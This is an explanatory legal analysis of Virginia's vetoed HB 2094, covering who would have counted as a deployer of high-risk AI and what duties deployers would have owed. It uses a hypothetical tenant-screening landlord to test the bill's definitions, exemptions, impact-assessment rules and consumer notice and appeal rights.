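# Deployer duties in HB 2094, Michelle Maldonado's vetoed Virginia bill on high-risk AI

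## What HB 2094 was and which businesses its duties would have covered

HB 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, was a 2025 bill in the Virginia General Assembly on the use of AI in decisions about housing, jobs, loans, health care and similar matters. It would have imposed duties on developers, who build or substantially modify the AI systems, and on deployers, the businesses that use them to make decisions about people. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it, so it never took effect. Much of the argument over the bill was about how many businesses would have counted as deployers.

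The bill's sponsor was Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democratic delegate from Northern Virginia. Her official biography, Virginia DHCD's *Delegate Michelle Maldonado*, describes her as a former technology lawyer and tech leader who founded and chairs the General Assembly's Technology & Innovation Caucus. In an interview about the bill, Pluribus News' *The Virginia lawmaker behind AI anti-discrimination legislation*, she said that hiring software had already removed women and people of color from the lists that human resources staff saw, and that AI in housing lotteries had already had unintended consequences. She wanted a check before release, much like the quality assurance that software companies already do, in which someone would notice if a group was missing from the output and find out whether there was a good explanation. Virginia Mercury's *These bills would regulate high-risk artificial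 intelligence use in Virginia* (2025) also reported that tenant-screening algorithms had kept some applicants from getting homes.

Several AI bills failed in Virginia's 2024 session, according to Palissery's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), prepared for the legislature's technology commission. Maldonado filed HB 2094 on January 7, 2025. The House passed it 51–47 on February 4, the Senate passed its own version 21–19 on February 19, and the House accepted that version 52–46 the next day, according to VPAP's *HB2094* (2025). Governor Youngkin vetoed the bill on March 24, citing the burden on smaller firms among other reasons (IAPP, *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*). The House sustained the veto on April 2. The act would have taken effect on July 1, 2026.

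### The test for coverage

A business would have owed the deployer duties only if it met several linked definitions. The enrolled text, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), defines a deployer as any "person" doing business in Virginia that uses a high-risk AI system to make a consequential decision there. "Person" includes individuals, companies, partnerships and trusts, but excludes government.

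The bill would have covered only systems based on machine learning, meaning statistical models that are developed from data and can draw inferences about new cases without explicit human instruction. A rule that a person writes, such as rejecting every applicant with an eviction in the past five years, would not have counted as AI.

The person affected has to be a consumer, defined as a Virginia resident "acting only in an individual or household context". The definition expressly excludes anyone acting in a commercial or employment context.

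Next comes the consequential decision, which has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a consumer gets one of nine things:

- parole, probation, a pardon or other release from incarceration or court supervision
- education enrollment or an education opportunity
- access to employment
- a financial or lending service
- access to health care services
- housing
- insurance
- marital status
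- a legal service

The bill covered decisions about the "provision or denial" of certain services. Colorado's 2024 AI law, on which legislators closely modeled the Virginia bill, also covered the cost and terms of such services. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon noted in its comparison of the two, *Virginia's Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line*, that Virginia left these out. So a tool that approved a tenant but set a higher deposit would probably have fallen outside the bill.

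The system itself must also be high-risk, which is harder to determine. A high-risk system is one "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision autonomously or to be a substantial factor in making one, but the bill does not specify whose intention counts. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) took it to be the developer's, which would mean that a system might not be high-risk even if a deployer used it for a high-risk purpose. In Colorado, by contrast, the system's use would determine whether it was high-risk. Consumer Reports' *House Bill 2094* (2025), a letter to a Senate committee, warned that a developer could sidestep the law by marketing its tool as "assisting" in decisions.

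The definition excludes systems that otherwise met this description if they were intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a completed human activity, detect patterns in past decisions, or perform a task preparatory to an assessment. It also excludes nineteen named technologies. Most are ordinary tools such as calculators, spreadsheets, and spam filters, but the list also includes anti-fraud tools without facial recognition and some chatbots.

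A substantial factor has to come from an AI system, be capable of altering the outcome, and be the "principal basis" for the decision. The enrolled bill refers to a factor that "uses" the principal basis, but this must mean "is", the word used in a House committee's January 27 draft of the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025). The definitions are also circular, because "principal basis" is defined by reference to the output of a high-risk system, and whether a system is high-risk can depend on whether its output is a principal basis. A court would have had to disregard this circularity to apply the definitions.

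### What human review changes

The bill's coverage depends mostly on the term "principal basis", which means making a decision based on the output without (i) human review or other involvement or (ii) "meaningful consideration by a human". If a tool's makers intend its scores as one factor for a person to consider before deciding, the scores are not the principal basis. The tool is then not a substantial factor and not high-risk, so none of the deployer duties would apply. Under Colorado's law, any AI output that assists in the decision and can alter the outcome is a substantial factor, so the same tool could easily be covered there.

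If a person only clicks "approve", coverage depends on the word "or" between clause (i), on human review, and clause (ii), on meaningful human consideration. If lacking either is enough, the tool is still covered, because somebody reviewed the output but nobody meaningfully considered it. A deployer's lawyer would reply that "without food or water" means with neither, so any human review at all takes the tool out of coverage. Because a decision that nobody reviewed cannot have had anybody's meaningful consideration, the lawyer's reading makes clause (ii) redundant and the other reading makes clause (i) redundant.

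The stronger reading still seems to be that a cursory human sign-off would not have taken a system out of coverage. The word "meaningful" would have been unnecessary if any human review were enough, and the bill's last section directs that provisions protecting consumers "be construed broadly". Some law firms' paraphrases also favor this reading. Saul Ewing's *Virginia Passes Second Of Its Kind AI Anti-Discrimination Statute* describes the covered systems as those that operate without meaningful human oversight. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation* uses "without meaningful human oversight" in its summary but "without human oversight" under the definitions. The bill doesn't define "meaningful", so nobody could have been sure which reading would apply.

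### An invented landlord

Suppose a private landlord in Virginia buys a tenant-screening tool. Its machine-learning model scores 1,000 applicants a year on their credit and eviction records and automatically rejects 300 of them. The vendor sells the tool for that purpose, and nobody in the landlord's office reviews the scores before the rejections go out.

This landlord is a deployer. The business is a "person", the model uses machine learning, and a refusal to rent is a denial of housing. The applicants are consumers if they live in Virginia and want the home for themselves. That definition appears to miss people moving into the state, such as an applicant who still lives in Maryland. The vendor intended the tool to decide autonomously, and no human reviews its decisions. The tool also issues the rejection, so it does more than the "preparatory task" the landlord might claim it performs.

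The landlord has a better argument under the exemptions. Under one of them, nothing in the bill restricts a deployer's ability to provide a product or service that a consumer specifically requested, to perform a contract with a consumer, or to take steps at a consumer's request before entering into one. A lease applicant has arguably requested those steps. Shook, Hardy & Bacon and Greenberg Traurig both list these clauses among the exclusions without much comment. Read broadly, the clauses would exempt almost every lender, landlord and school, since people normally apply for the things on the list of nine. Read more narrowly, they protect the ability to offer the service, which a duty to assess a tool or explain a refusal does not restrict. The bill requires the deployer to prove that an exemption applies and calls for exemptions to be read narrowly. The landlord would probably lose this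 argument, but the bill should have been drafted to rule it out.

Suppose the landlord turns off automatic rejection and has a leasing agent review every score. If the agent opens the file, considers how much an old eviction case matters, and sometimes overrules the tool, the score is no longer the principal basis for the decision. On the usual reading, the bill would not cover the landlord. But the agent might instead spend half a minute on each applicant and confirm whatever the tool recommends, finishing the year's 1,000 reviews in a little over eight hours. Whether the bill covers this kind of rubber-stamping depends on the disputed "or" and the undefined word "meaningful". The bill sets no minimum time for a review and does not require that the reviewer have authority to disagree.

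The intended use of the tool complicates both versions. The vendor built it to reject people automatically, and hiring an agent doesn't change the vendor's intent, so on a strict reading the tool might stay high-risk even with a careful reviewer. The landlord would argue that the tool as now set up has a different purpose. In the opposite case, a vendor sells the tool as an aid to leasing agents, but the landlord switches on automatic rejection. On Alston & Bird's reading, that landlord may have no duties under the bill, although the outcome for the 300 applicants is the same as in the first version.

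### Public bodies and employers

The bill's list of consequential decisions began with parole, probation and pardons, but government could not be a deployer. Greenberg Traurig observed that it was unclear which private decisions these entries, or the one for marital status, could cover. They might have covered a private contractor that supervises people on probation. They would not have covered a company that sold risk scores only to a parole board, because the board was not a deployer and so the company was not a developer either. The split between public and private seems to have been deliberate, which makes it odder that parole stayed on the list. Virginia Mercury reported in January 2025 that Senator Lashrecse Aird was preparing a separate bill, SB 1214, on high-risk AI in public bodies.

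The bill's coverage of employment is harder to determine. "Access to employment" is on the list, but a person in an "employment context" is not a consumer. Ogletree Deakins, a firm that advises employers, reasoned that a job applicant is still a private individual looking for work, whereas an employee acts in an employment context. On that reading, the bill would have covered applicants but probably not employees under AI monitoring.

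Other firms read the bill's coverage of employment more narrowly or more broadly. WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor's Signature in Virginia* described "a carve-out for employers using AI" in the definition of consumer, without separating applicants from staff. Fisher Phillips' *Virginia Lawmakers Pass AI Discrimination Law* listed hiring, promotions and terminations as covered, and Saul Ewing also thought hirings and terminations were likely to be covered. Ogletree Deakins' reading is more persuasive. If applicants were not consumers, "access to employment" would apply to almost nothing. "Access" is also a strange word for a promotion or a dismissal, since both affect people who already have the job.

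### Banks, insurers, health providers and small firms

Some private businesses would have had no duties under the bill despite meeting every definition in it. The conditions for this differed by industry, and short summaries tend to oversimplify them.

Banks, credit unions, mortgage lenders and their affiliates and service providers would have counted as compliant if a state or federal regulator had jurisdiction over them under published guidance or regulations on high-risk AI. The bill's sentence on this breaks off after "and such guidance or regulations". In the next subsection, on insurers, the same phrase is followed by a requirement that the guidance or regulations "aid in the prevention and mitigation of algorithmic discrimination". The drafters seem to have intended a similar condition for banks and accidentally left it out.

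The bill did not apply to insurers if the State Corporation Commission or a comparable federal body regulated them and could examine them under existing rules on unfair discrimination or under suitable AI guidance.

The health care exemption covers organizations subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, when they provide AI recommendations that take effect only if a health care provider acts on them, or when they use AI for administration, quality measurement, security or internal performance. A hospital that let software refuse treatment by itself would not clearly qualify. The exemption's scope is less clear for telehealth. Read literally, it applies to any business that "facilitates or engages in" telehealth, without further conditions, so a clinic offering video appointments could claim it for its hiring software too. Ogletree Deakins read the conditions as applying to telehealth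 providers as well, which is more sensible but harder to support from the grammar.

The bill also exempted anyone developing or deploying a system that was approved by a federal agency or by an entity under the Federal Housing Finance Agency, or that met federal standards at least as strict as the bill's own. It exempted AI that the federal government acquired, except when the AI was used in decisions about employment or housing.

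HB 2094's duties would have applied to deployers of any size. Colorado's law exempts some deployers with fewer than fifty employees from part of their duties, but Virginia's bill left out that exemption, as both Shook, Hardy & Bacon and Greenberg Traurig noted.

### The quarrel over the narrow scope

Consumer advocates thought the test left out too many businesses. Three days before the Senate vote, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Consumer Federation of America sent senators a letter, EPIC's *H.B. 2094, Virginia High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), headed "oppose unless amended". They supported the bill's goal but said the bill "falls far short". On coverage, they asked the Senate to close the loopholes in "high-risk" and "substantial factor", delete the exclusion of people in a commercial or employment context, and stop exempting entire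 entities. The enrolled text still has all of these features.

Five days before that letter, Consumer Reports explained that a company would judge for itself whether a tool was the principal basis for its decisions. If it concluded that the tool was not, it would also escape the disclosure duties, and an enforcer would be unlikely to notice if that conclusion was wrong. Consumer Reports cited Cornell researchers who found very low compliance with New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, and attributed it partly to the law's definition of "substantial factor", which is similar to the bill's. The organization proposed Colorado's test instead, which is met if the output assists in the decision. It also wanted to cut the exclusion for a "narrow procedural task", which might cover the scoring of résumés or housing applications. Fisher Phillips likewise told employers that résumé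 sorting might well fall outside the bill.

The argument for a narrow scope is that it spares low-risk tools and applies the duties only to software that actually makes decisions. Law360's *Virginia AI Bills Could Serve As Nationwide Model* suggested that other states might find the draft legislation's tighter definitions more pragmatic and business-friendly. Maldonado defended the bill as a compromise. She told a Senate committee on February 12 that every stakeholder "got something out of this bill" and had also failed to get something into it (Andrews, *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*). She told Pluribus News that guardrails should be "breathable and flexible", but not so flexible that they fail to hold people accountable.

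The defense works better for some tools than for others. Spell-checkers and spreadsheets did not need a narrow definition of "substantial factor", because the list of nineteen technologies already excluded them. The principal-basis test would have exempted software that scores people and leaves the last step to a person. Such software may well be low-risk if that person reviews the scores seriously, but under HB 2094 the deployer would have been the first, and often the only, judge of whether that happened. A landlord who wrongly counted the half-minute review as meaningful would have sent the same 300 refusals without giving applicants any of the bill's notices.

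## Duties before use: the risk management program and the impact assessment

HB 2094 would have required a deployer to have a risk management program and complete an impact assessment for each high-risk AI system before using that system on anyone. Both requirements supported a more general duty to take reasonable care against discrimination.

### The duty of care

Deployers would have had to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. HB 2094 defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful unequal treatment or effects that result from the use of an AI system and disfavor people on a protected ground. The grounds included race, sex, age, disability, limited English proficiency and reproductive health. The definition excluded a business's testing of its own system for bias, efforts to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity, and the conduct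 of private clubs.

The word "unlawful" limits the duty considerably. Suppose the landlord's screening tool automatically rejects 150 of 600 applicants (25%) from one ethnic group and 150 of 400 (37.5%) from another in a year. That gap is algorithmic discrimination only if it is unlawful, which would normally depend on fair housing law and on how good a reason the landlord has for relying on credit and eviction records.

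If the attorney general sued, the court would have started from a rebuttable presumption that the deployer had taken reasonable care, provided that it had complied with the bill's section on deployers. The attorney general could still have tried to prove otherwise, for example by showing that the landlord completed every document but ignored a vendor's warning about older applicants. The same section contains the duties on notices and appeals, so a landlord with a perfect assessment who never told applicants about the tool would have lost the presumption. (Read literally, the deployer must also comply with the duty of care before the court can presume that it did, but a court would hardly have read it that way.)

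The presumption would have helped only against the attorney general. Under the bill's last clause, compliance would not have relieved anyone of liability under existing law, so a rejected applicant could still have brought a fair housing claim.

### The risk management program

The deployer's policy must set out the principles, processes and personnel the deployer will use to identify, mitigate and document foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The landlord's policy might be a few pages long. It could commit the business to refusing people only on grounds it can justify, require refusal rates to be compared every three months, and name an office manager who can switch the tool off. The deployer must also have put the program into practice.

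The program must be reasonable in light of the latest version of one of these:

- the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency
- ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI
- another nationally or internationally recognized framework, if it is substantially equivalent to the bill's own requirements and at least as strict
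- a framework that the attorney general designates, if it is substantially equivalent to NIST's and at least as strict

The deployer could choose among the frameworks and did not have to adopt all of the one it chose, because its program only had to be reasonable in light of that framework. The bill doesn't mention the deployer's size here, so a landlord with one office would have had to argue that a shorter program was reasonable for a small business.

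### What NIST and ISO ask of an organization

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) presents the framework as voluntary guidance that organizations can apply "in varying degrees and capacities". Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. "Govern" covers the whole organization, including its policies and who is responsible for what. The other three can apply to a single system. An organization maps the system's purpose, setting and likely effects on people, measures the risks by testing and tracking them, and manages them by deciding which to address and how. In the landlord's case, mapping might reveal that the tool counts eviction cases that the tenant won. Measuring would show how many refusals depend on those cases, and managing might mean having the vendor remove them.

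NIST released version 1.0 of the framework in January 2023. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency added a generative AI profile in July 2024 and a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026, and it is now revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

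Because HB 2094 relied on the "latest version" of NIST's framework, a federal rewrite could have changed the test for a reasonable anti-discrimination program without a vote by Virginia's legislature. It is unclear how much the test would have changed. Version 1.0 also lists managing harmful bias as a trait of trustworthy AI, and NIST's summary of the instruction doesn't mention that.

The ISO standard is more formal. ISO's *Information technology* (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and processes through which an organization controls its use of AI. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organization then assesses and treats its AI risks, assesses the impact of its systems, and makes sure its staff are competent. It must also monitor the results, run internal audits and correct failures. The 2023 text is still current.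 European and British standards bodies adopted it in 2026, and BSI's *Artificial intelligence management system* (2026) confirms that the new edition has the same requirements and guidance.

### The presumption of conformity

Another sentence in the bill would have given the frameworks a much stronger effect. High-risk systems "in conformity with" the latest NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognized framework, "or parts thereof", would have been presumed to meet the "related requirements" of the section. The sentence appears once in the rules for developers and twice in those for deployers, under the risk program and the impact assessment. A deployer could have combined it with the presumption about reasonable care, using conformity with a framework as evidence of compliance with the section and, in turn, of reasonable care.

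The main argument for the clause is that "reasonable" is vague, and businesses want to know what to do. Adam Cappio of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that supported the bill, told Andrews that naming the NIST and ISO standards showed industry how to comply. A company working in several states could also have used one program for all of them. The presumption wouldn't have given companies immunity if the attorney general could rebut it. The clause omits the word "rebuttable", which the bill uses for the duty of care, but a court would probably have allowed rebuttal here too.

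The clause refers to systems, but both frameworks are mainly about what organizations do. NIST has no official certificate for its framework, so the landlord would have had to argue from its own records that the screening tool "conformed". Auditors can issue certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, but they certify a management system, which the organization may choose to limit to part of its business. A property company could have obtained a certificate for the department that runs its customer-service chatbot without the auditor looking at tenant screening. A certificate that covered screening would be useful evidence that the company had a process for finding and correcting bias, but it wouldn't show that the tool treats applicants fairly.

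Summaries of the bill tended to correct this without saying so. Andrews described deployers whose practices conform to a framework, and Ogletree Deakins described risk programs that rely on one. Both descriptions make more sense than the enrolled text.

The phrase "or parts thereof" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a deployer that follows ISO's rules on documents gets a presumption only about its documents, or that following any part of a framework earns a presumption covering the whole section. The word "related" favors the narrower reading, though the drafters could easily have made this explicit.

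The clause is also too lenient toward other frameworks. A deployer could build its program on an alternative to NIST and ISO only if the alternative was at least as strict as the bill. The presumption has no such condition, so a court could still have presumed that a program was adequate when its framework was less strict than the bill. European practice is stricter. NSAI's *Information technology* (2026), the Irish catalog entry for the ISO standard, warns that under the EU product laws it refers to, a standard creates a presumption of conformance only if the EU has cited it in its Official Journal.

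The case for giving businesses a known target is good, but it supports a narrower clause than this one. Presuming a certified program to be reasonable would have given businesses most of the certainty they wanted. The landlord would still have had to show separately that the assessment of the tool was adequate.

### The eight parts of the impact assessment

The impact assessment is about a particular tool. The bill lists eight things it must include, and the landlord's answers might look like this:

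| Required content | The landlord's entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Purpose, uses, setting and benefits; any known or foreseeable risk of discrimination, its nature, and steps taken against it | Screens rental applicants and saves staff time. Eviction records may disfavor some ethnic groups. The vendor has removed cases that the tenant won. |
| 2. After an update, whether the uses match those the developer intended | Blank before first use. Later: still screens rental applicants, as the vendor intends. |
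| 3. Categories of input data, and the outputs | Credit and eviction records go in; a score and an acceptance or refusal come out. |
| 4. Categories of data the deployer used to customize the system | None, or the landlord's past rent records if the vendor tuned the model on them. |
| 5. Metrics for performance and known limitations | Share of accepted tenants who miss rent in their first year; refusal rates by group. |
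| 6. Transparency measures, including any notice that the system is in use | A notice on the application form. |
| 7. Monitoring after deployment, user safeguards and oversight | The office manager reviews refusals every three months and handles complaints. |
| 8. Analysis of validity and reliability by standard industry practices, and a description of metrics | Whether low scores predict missed rent, and whether the same file always gets the same score. |

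Item 5 requires a list of the metrics used to evaluate "performance and known limitations", and item 8 requires a description of them. The repetition looks accidental, and one good description would presumably have satisfied both.

A more serious weakness is that both items cover "any metrics" the deployer used, and the bill never requires the landlord to compare refusal rates between groups. An assessment could truthfully report that the tool refused 30% of applicants without revealing that the two groups' rates were 25% and 37.5%. The first item does require the landlord to disclose known or reasonably foreseeable risks, and a careful landlord would look for such a gap to answer it. But a careless one could write that it knew of no risk, and the attorney general would then have to show that the risk was foreseeable.

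The eighth item is the most demanding because it calls for an analysis instead of a description. The analysis is hard to do well because the landlord can see whether the applicants it accepted pay their rent, but never finds out whether the 300 it refused would have paid. It would have to rely heavily on the vendor's tests, and "standard industry practices" for such tests were still unsettled when the act would have taken effect. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST was taking comments until October 2026 on a draft method for organizations to design their own AI evaluations.

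### Timing, reuse and records

The landlord must complete the assessment before it first deploys the tool, and again before it uses a "significant update" to make consequential decisions. Colorado's 2024 law was stricter. According to Alston & Bird, that law required an assessment at least once a year and within 90 days after a substantial modification became available, plus a separate annual review for discrimination. Virginia's bill required neither an annual assessment nor an annual review.

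This makes the seventh item in the table partly empty, because the landlord writes its first assessment before the tool has processed any applications and has no monitoring to describe yet. If the vendor never makes a significant update, the landlord never has to revisit that item, even if the local rental market changes and different people start being refused. The deployer should notice such changes while maintaining its risk management program, as the bill requires, but the bill sets no schedule for that maintenance either.

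The bill also does not define "significant update", as Alston & Bird pointed out. It does define "intentional and substantial modification", roughly a deliberate change that creates a new material risk of discrimination, but uses that term for other duties. It is unclear whether the two terms mean the same thing, and the attorney general had no express power to settle the question by making rules.

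Two provisions would have reduced the paperwork. One assessment could have covered a "comparable set" of systems, so a landlord using the same screening tool in six buildings would not have needed six assessments. An assessment made under another law would also have counted if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect. This is sensible for companies that already assess their software, but what counted would have depended on how strictly a court read "similar". For example, a privacy assessment of the screening tool that covered the storage of credit reports in detail but barely mentioned discrimination should not have qualified.

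The bill has two record-keeping rules. The first requires the deployer to keep each assessment and all related records for three years. The second requires it to keep all records concerning each assessment, including the raw data used to evaluate performance, for as long as it uses the system and for at least three years afterward. If the landlord completed its assessment in July 2026 and retired the tool in July 2031, it would presumably have to keep the records until July 2029 under the first rule and July 2034 under the second. Alston & Bird advised following the longer rule, which makes the shorter one redundant. The longer rule would help anyone investigating an old refusal. If the landlord had tested the tool on real applicants' files, it would also have to keep that data for eight years.

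### What the deployer needs from the developer

A landlord that buys a screening tool usually can't see how it works, so several of the eight answers have to come from the vendor. Under the bill, a developer had to disclose a high-risk system's intended uses, known limitations and foreseeable discrimination risks before providing it. The developer also had to describe how it had evaluated the system, what it had done to reduce the risks, and how a person should use and monitor it. To the extent "feasible and necessary", the developer had to add documents such as system cards (standard summaries of an AI system) or its own impact assessments, so that the deployer could complete an assessment.

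This help has limits. The developer could withhold trade secrets and confidential information, although it had to give notice and explain why. Andrews noted that the bill also did not require a summary of the model's training data. The landlord might therefore never learn whether the tool had been built on records from a very different rental market. Standard forms for such documents were also at an early stage. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reported in July that NIST had just released a first version of its templates for public-facing documentation. Cappio thought the bill might shift too many obligations from developers to deployers, though he considered the deployers' duties reasonable in practice.

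A deployer that changed the tool enough to create a new material risk of discrimination would have taken on the developer's documentation duties. It would not have taken them on by customizing the tool for legitimate business reasons, within its intended purpose and without materially changing the risk of discrimination.

The bill's deadlines for correcting disclosures fit poorly with its requirement that a deployer assess a significant update before using it. After a substantial modification, the developer has 90 days to correct its disclosures, and the deployer has 30 days to correct its own after the developer notifies it of the change. If the vendor modified the tool on March 1 and told the landlord only when it updated its documents on May 30, the landlord's disclosures could be out of date until June 29. If the vendor runs the software and updates it online, the landlord could also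 break the assessment rule without knowing that anything had changed. The landlord's best protection would have been a contract requiring the vendor to give advance notice.

### The risk statement and the lack of outside checks

The deployer would also have had to provide a "clear and readily available" statement summarizing how it manages foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This statement was the only part of the risk work that the bill would have made public, and it could have been short. The landlord might have written that it reviews refusals every three months and has removed some eviction cases from the data. It would not have had to publish the assessment, its refusal rates or a list of the high-risk systems it uses, which Colorado's law required.

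The bill would have largely left deployers to assess themselves. It required no independent audit of the program, the assessment or the tool, and no routine filing with the state, though the attorney general could have demanded the documents in an investigation. Deployers that chose ISO/IEC 42001 would have faced some added scrutiny, because the standard requires internal audits and certification requires an outside auditor. But those audits check the management system rather than the tool itself, and a deployer could have chosen the NIST framework instead.

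In an interview on November 14, 2025, almost eight months after the veto, Maldonado told Fisher Phillips (2025) that "we don't have infrastructure across industry" of people with the skills to audit AI systems. She wanted government and business to work together to build an "independent capacity" for these audits. She also said she had worked with chambers of commerce and nonprofits on parts of past legislation that seemed too onerous, such as certain audit provisions.

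Her point is a fair reason not to have required every landlord and lender to hire an auditor by July 2026, especially since DQS, a company that certifies management systems, says the accreditation arrangements for ISO/IEC 42001 are still being developed. It is a weaker reason for not requiring routine filing, because landlords could have sent the state their assessments without hiring anyone, and officials could have checked a sample.

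## Duties to the person affected: notice, reasons, correction and appeal

HB 2094 would have required deployers to tell people about a high-risk AI system before or when using it to interact with them. After some adverse decisions, deployers would also have had to give the person affected reasons, a chance to correct data and a chance to appeal.

Ana and Ben, two hypothetical Virginia residents looking for a home, are among the 300 applicants whom the landlord's tool rejects in a year. Ana has good credit, but the tool finds an eviction judgment under her name that is really against another woman with the same name. Ben has never faced eviction. The tool predicts from the income he entered on the application form that he would miss rent, and it rejects him before looking up any records.

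### What the notice had to include

The notice had to cover the system's purpose and nature, the nature of the decision, the deployer's contact information, and a description of the system in plain language. In the enrolled text from the Virginia General Assembly, the description has five parts:

- the personal characteristics or attributes that the system measures or assesses
- the method by which it does so
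- how those characteristics are relevant to the decision
- any human components of the system
- how the automated components inform the decision

The landlord could have fitted all of this on the application form:

> We use screening software to accept or reject rental applications. It is a statistical model that estimates how likely you are to miss rent. It assesses your income, how reliably you have paid your debts, and whether a court has ordered your eviction. It takes your income from this form and the rest from credit reports and court records. In our vendor's data, these factors predicted missed rent. No employee checks the software's decisions before they take effect. You can call our office at the number above with questions.

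The sentence about what predicted missed rent is the hardest to write honestly, because the landlord depends on the vendor for that information. The bill did not require the notice to include evidence, but a landlord that had analyzed the tool's validity for its impact assessment would have had some basis for the sentence.

The bill as introduced required only a plain-language description, without the five parts. The January 27 House committee draft added them. It also required a link to a public web page that explained the system's logic and the main factors affecting its output, and gave the results of the latest impact assessment. Applicants, journalists and researchers could have used these pages to compare landlords' tools. The enrolled bill kept the five parts but dropped the web page.

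### A tool that works in the background

The landlord might never have owed Ana or Ben this notice. The bill makes it due by the time the deployer uses the system "to interact with a consumer", and applicants often have no contact with the software that scores them. Consumer Reports gave nearly the same example in its letter to the Senate committee, describing a landlord who rates a housing applicant with AI while the applicant deals only with the landlord. It asked the committee to require the notice whenever a deployer used a high-risk system to make a consequential decision about someone, as Colorado's 2024 law did. The enrolled bill kept the "interact" wording.

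On a narrow reading, whether applicants receive notice would depend on how they apply. If Ana types her details into a web page and the tool rejects her on the screen, she has arguably interacted with it. If she gives a paper form to a leasing agent who enters it later, she probably hasn't, even though the same model makes the same decision.

Alston & Bird summarized the notice as due no later than when the deployer deploys the system, as it would be under a broader reading. That reading has good support in the bill. Much of the required content concerns how a system informs a decision, which would be strange in a rule about conversations with software. The bill also excludes many chatbots from its definition of high-risk systems, so few tools would need a notice under the narrow reading. Finally, it directs courts to construe consumer protections broadly.

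The bill's next paragraph, however, refers to a deployer that "has deployed" a system to make a decision about a consumer. The drafters knew how to describe background use, so a court could conclude that they meant something else by "interact". The wording may come from mixing two duties in Colorado's law that Alston & Bird described separately. One is to tell people that a high-risk system will help make a decision about them, and the other is to tell them when they are talking to a bot.

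The same sentence mistakenly requires the deployer to disclose "that the deployer is interacting with an artificial intelligence system", when the drafters must have meant the consumer. The mistake was in the bill as introduced, and legislators never corrected it. The literal wording does fit tenant screening quite well, since the landlord uses the software.

### Who gets reasons

The landlord must send both applicants its decision "without undue delay". The January 27 draft gave deployers three business days. The landlord's other duties to Ana and Ben differ because the bill requires reasons, correction and appeal only if the decision is adverse and "based on personal data" beyond what the person gave the deployer directly.

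Ana's refusal rests on a court record that she did not supply, so she appears to qualify for a statement of reasons, a chance to correct the data, and an appeal. Ben supplied the income figure himself, so he gets only the refusal. If he typed $3,400 a month instead of $4,300, the bill gives him no way to find out that the mistake led to the refusal and no right to have the decision reviewed.

Neither January version of the bill contained the condition. It appeared in a draft offered on February 12 (Virginia General Assembly, 2025) and stayed in the enrolled text. Greenberg Traurig noted that it set a higher threshold than Colorado's law. Alston & Bird's summary of the duty left it out, so a reader would have expected Ben to get reasons too.

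The condition makes some sense, because people know what they wrote on a form but may not know that a business has looked up a court record. But they still wouldn't know which answer counted against them, or whether the software misread it. The effect on hiring would have been larger. An employer whose tool scored only résumés would not have owed rejected applicants any reasons, even though hiring software was one of Maldonado's examples of the problem.

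Many tools use both kinds of information, and it's unclear what "based on" would mean for them. Suppose the tool had also counted Ben's credit report, which was clean. The landlord would argue that it refused him only because of his income. Ben would answer that the model combined everything into one score, so the refusal was based on all of it. He would get his reasons if "based on" covers everything the model used, but not if it covers only the information that changed the outcome.

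HB 2094 never defines "personal data", which complicates Ana's case too. Virginia's existing privacy law, the Consumer Data Protection Act, defines the term in *§ 59.1-575. Definitions*, which excludes publicly available information, including anything lawfully made available through government records. If a court borrowed that definition, a landlord could reject applicants because of court eviction records without explaining the decision to any of them.

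A court probably should not have borrowed it for this purpose, because HB 2094 expressly adopts definitions from other laws for several terms, such as "bank" and "insurer", but not for this one. Ana would also have an argument that most people with eviction records lack. The court record is accurate about the other woman, and the error is the link between that record and Ana, which does not appear in any government record.

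### A sample statement of reasons

The statement must give the principal reason or reasons for the decision. It must include how far and in what way the AI system contributed, the type of data the system processed, and the sources of that data. The landlord might write to Ana:

> We have rejected your rental application. The main reason is an eviction judgment from 2023. Our screening software scored your application and rejected it without review by an employee. It used your credit history from a credit bureau, eviction records our vendor collected from Virginia courts, and the income on your application. If any of this information is wrong, or if you want a person to review the decision, you can contact our office manager.

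Ana would see at once that something was wrong, since no court has ever ordered her eviction. The bill did not require the landlord to tell Ana her score, the passing score, or what would have changed the result. It also set no deadline for the statement, because "without undue delay" applied to sending the decision.

The bill also does not explain how to find the principal reason when a model combines many factors. Federal credit rules offer some methods that a landlord could have copied. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9* suggests comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the minimum. If those people average 25 points for eviction history and 24 for credit, and Ana gets 0 and 28, her eviction history is the principal reason. This works well for a simple points system, but a more complicated model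 may not give separate points for each factor. The landlord would then need the vendor to supply the reasons.

### Correcting the data

The bill would have given Ana an opportunity to correct inaccurate personal data that the tool processed, "pursuant to the provisions of the Consumer Data Protection Act". That phrase is a problem because the Act does not apply to most small businesses. The Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-576. Scope; exemptions* limits the Act to businesses that, in a calendar year, control or process the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers, or at least 25,000 if they get more than half their gross revenue from selling personal data. A landlord with 1,000 applicants a year is far below both thresholds.

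The phrase has two possible readings for such a landlord. On the narrow reading, Ana can correct her data only if the Act already gives her that right, so this landlord owes her no correction. On the broad reading, HB 2094 itself gives her the right against any deployer, and the Act supplies only the procedure.

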